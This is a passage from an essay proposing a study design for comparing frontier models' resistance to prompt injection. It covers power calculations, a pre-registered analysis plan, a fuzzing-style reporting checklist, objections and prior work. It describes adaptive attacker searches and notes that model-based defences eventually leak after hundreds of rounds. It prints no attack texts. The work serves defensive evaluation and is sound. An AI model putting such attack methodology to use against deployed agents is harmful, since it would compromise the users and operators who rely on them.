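If ρ is 0.3, a scenario costs $400 and a search (20 attempts on each of four models) costs $16, R is about 8. If a search costs ten times as much, R is about 2. An R of 5 is a compromise between these two values.

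Other agent studies have found that repeating the same tasks soon stops helping. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback* (2026) ran 13 repeats on each of 36 coding tasks, or 468 comparisons for each model. Based on the paper's clustering figures, these provided as little information as 38 independent comparisons. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) estimated that evaluating every system ten times instead of once would cost an extra $145,000. Even unlimited repeats would have lowered the smallest gain the study could detect only from about 6.4 points to 5.9.

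The longer searches show that resistance can keep falling well after 20 attempts. Gemini 4 Argon resisted its strongest attacker in 87% of scenarios at 150 queries but only 66% at the full budget of up to 320. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), the strongest defences that relied on the model held for 247 to 277 rounds and then leaked nearly everything.

### What the study could detect

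The table shows which differences the model comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting. It assumes a ρ of 0.3 and the strictest threshold that Holm's method sets for six pairs of models.

| Success rate against the more resistant model | Detectable rate for the other, unpaired | Detectable rate if the two models' results have correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| 5% | 9.9% | 8.3% |
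| 20% | 28.0% | 25.6% |

The study could usually detect a five-point difference between models if attacks on the better model rarely succeed, but not if they succeed 20% of the time. The longer searches cover only 75 scenarios, so when success rates are near 20%, they could detect only gaps of about 20 points or more.

Results from real tests suggest these figures are realistic. With 84 tasks and no correction for comparing multiple pairs, *OpenGameEval* could detect a difference of 9.2 points between a typical pair of models. With 300 tasks, it would be able to detect a difference of about 4.9 points. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) estimates that detecting a five-point difference takes only 157 tasks, but it assumes that the better system never does worse than the other on any task.

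### The analysis plan

The testers should publish the plan before the first attack. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents' memory, is a good model. Its frozen plan treats the 60 test scenarios as the independent units and the 180 results as repeated measurements. A plan for this study could be:

1. The main measure is the share of searches that succeed within 20 attempts. The first attacker runs three searches per scenario and the second runs two, but both attackers count equally.
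2. To compare models, a computer resamples whole scenarios, keeping the results for all four models together. For each resample, it records the largest standardised difference among the six pairs and uses these to set the width of all six intervals. Schloegel and colleagues recommend this kind of correction for fuzzers.
3. One model counts as more resistant if the interval excludes zero and the measured difference is at least five points. Two models are tied if the whole interval lies within five points of zero. Anything else is undecided.
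4. Each model gets a range of possible ranks, based only on pairs with a clear winner.
5. If the two attackers put a pair in opposite orders, the testers report both results and don't rank that pair.
6. The testers plot success against the number of attempts. If two curves cross, they state which model does better at which budgets.

The rule for calling one model more resistant resembles one in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), which requires an interval that excludes zero and an effect of at least a minimum size. Ties are harder to establish when attacks succeed more often. If attacks succeeded 5% of the time against two equally resistant models, this study would establish a tie about nine times in ten. At 20%, it would do so only about half the time, even with pairing.

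The curves matter because a comparison at a single budget can favour one side. *Fair ASR* (2026) compared eight jailbreak methods at every budget from 1 to 100 calls and found that their ranking changed as the budget changed. *CounterSteer* (2026), a study of a defence against injections, compares models only at the same stated budget.

A mixed-effects model is useful as a second analysis. NIST found that these models often gave narrower intervals on ordinary benchmarks, but when few attacks succeed, their results depend too heavily on their assumptions to serve as the main analysis.

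### A reporting checklist

The left column summarises the advice of Schloegel and colleagues for fuzzing studies.

| In a fuzzing study | In a prompt injection study |
|---|---|
| Give exact versions of all programs and fuzzers | Give model versions, test dates, API route, harness, reasoning settings and active safeguards |
| Describe the seeds and give every fuzzer the same ones | Describe the starting attacks and strategy lists, and name any model used to prepare them |
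| Document the computing resources | Give attempts and cost for each attacker, including preparation |
| Run at least ten trials or calculate how many are needed | Give the numbers of scenarios, searches and attempts, and the calculation behind them |
| Run longer if results are still improving | Show the whole success curve |
| Use standard measures beside any new one | Define ASR, and give utility with and without attacks |
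| Explain how coverage was measured | Give the error rate of any judge separately for each model |
| Remove duplicate crashes and reproduce the rest | Group successful attacks by technique and re-run each one |
| Test each new component separately | Include the control without feedback |
| Report tests, effect sizes and uncertainty | Give an interval for every difference and a range for every rank |
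| Publish the code and data | Publish the outcome of every search in every scenario |
| Discuss threats to validity | Say who paid, who saw the scenarios early and which developers took part |

Publishing the outcome of every search takes almost no extra work and would let outsiders redo the analysis. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their paper because existing logs weren't detailed enough.

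### Objections

This study would be expensive for a university group, though a government institute or several big customers could share the cost. Damianakis and Psounis left out the strongest models because running four attackers on them with hundreds of attempts per scenario would have exceeded their budget. Researchers can save money by running only the model's next turn after it reads the planted text, as Kurakin and colleagues did, and confirming the successful attacks in full agent runs. This also ensures that every model sees the attack, but it misses attacks that take several steps to work.

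Publishing thousands of working attacks would help criminals. But Kurakin and colleagues complain that almost no adaptive attacker can be reproduced when a new model comes out, because researchers withhold their code or attack models for fear of misuse. Damianakis and Psounis released both their code and attacks. A compromise is to publish the harness, the analysis code and the technique behind each success, but give the attack texts only to the affected developers and a body such as CAISI, which already receives attack data from the Gray Swan competition.

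Developers' terms of use may forbid automated attacks, and a developer could suspend the testers' account during the study. The testers should get written permission first and name any developer that refuses. The permission shouldn't give developers a veto over the results, because they could use it to block unflattering comparisons.

A model may also change or disappear during the study. If the testers take the scenarios in random order and run all four models on each before moving on, the completed scenarios are still a random sample, so a study cut short remains valid but is less precise. Repeating a few fixed attacks every day would help reveal unannounced changes.

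The most serious objection is that the choice of model matters less than the design of the system around it. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses*, every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, but an output filter leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) describes a safeguard for groups of agents. It stopped every attack in one benchmark, but in another, groups using it completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than groups whose agents were safeguarded individually.

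A company that can restrict its agent's actions should do that first, whichever model it buys. But those restrictions can't stop a planted sentence from making a summary wrong, and some agents need broad permissions to be useful. The model's own resistance matters most in those cases. The product comparison would also show whether safeguards make the differences between models too small to matter.

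### What already exists

Two recent studies come close to parts of this design. *AutoPI* uses the same attacker against every target and reports success by number of attempts. It also compares attackers with equal amounts of computing, which matters because one attempt by a rival attacker took about 24 times as much computing as one by AutoPI's own. But the study tested only two models, on public scenarios.

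Kurakin and colleagues tested seven models on 100 new scenarios, with several attackers and the same query limit for all. However, Gemini generated the scenarios, four of the seven targets were Gemini models, and none were from Anthropic or OpenAI. The results are good evidence that Gemini 4 Argon is more resistant than the older Gemini models, but they can't help a buyer choose between Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

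*FrontierBreach*, from the security firm PromptArmor, uses long business tasks and programmed checks. The firm promotes it partly on its high attack success rates, so buyers should ask whether the firm chose attacks based on how well they worked on particular models.

Standards bodies have covered the simpler parts. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft guidance in January 2026 on choosing, running and reporting benchmarks, including those for agents. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published best practices that exclude red-teaming and agent evaluations. In August, NIST also launched a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. It covers only image analysis so far, according to Bordoloi (2026) in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*.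 If the programme were extended to agents, it could host the hidden scenarios for a study like this one.
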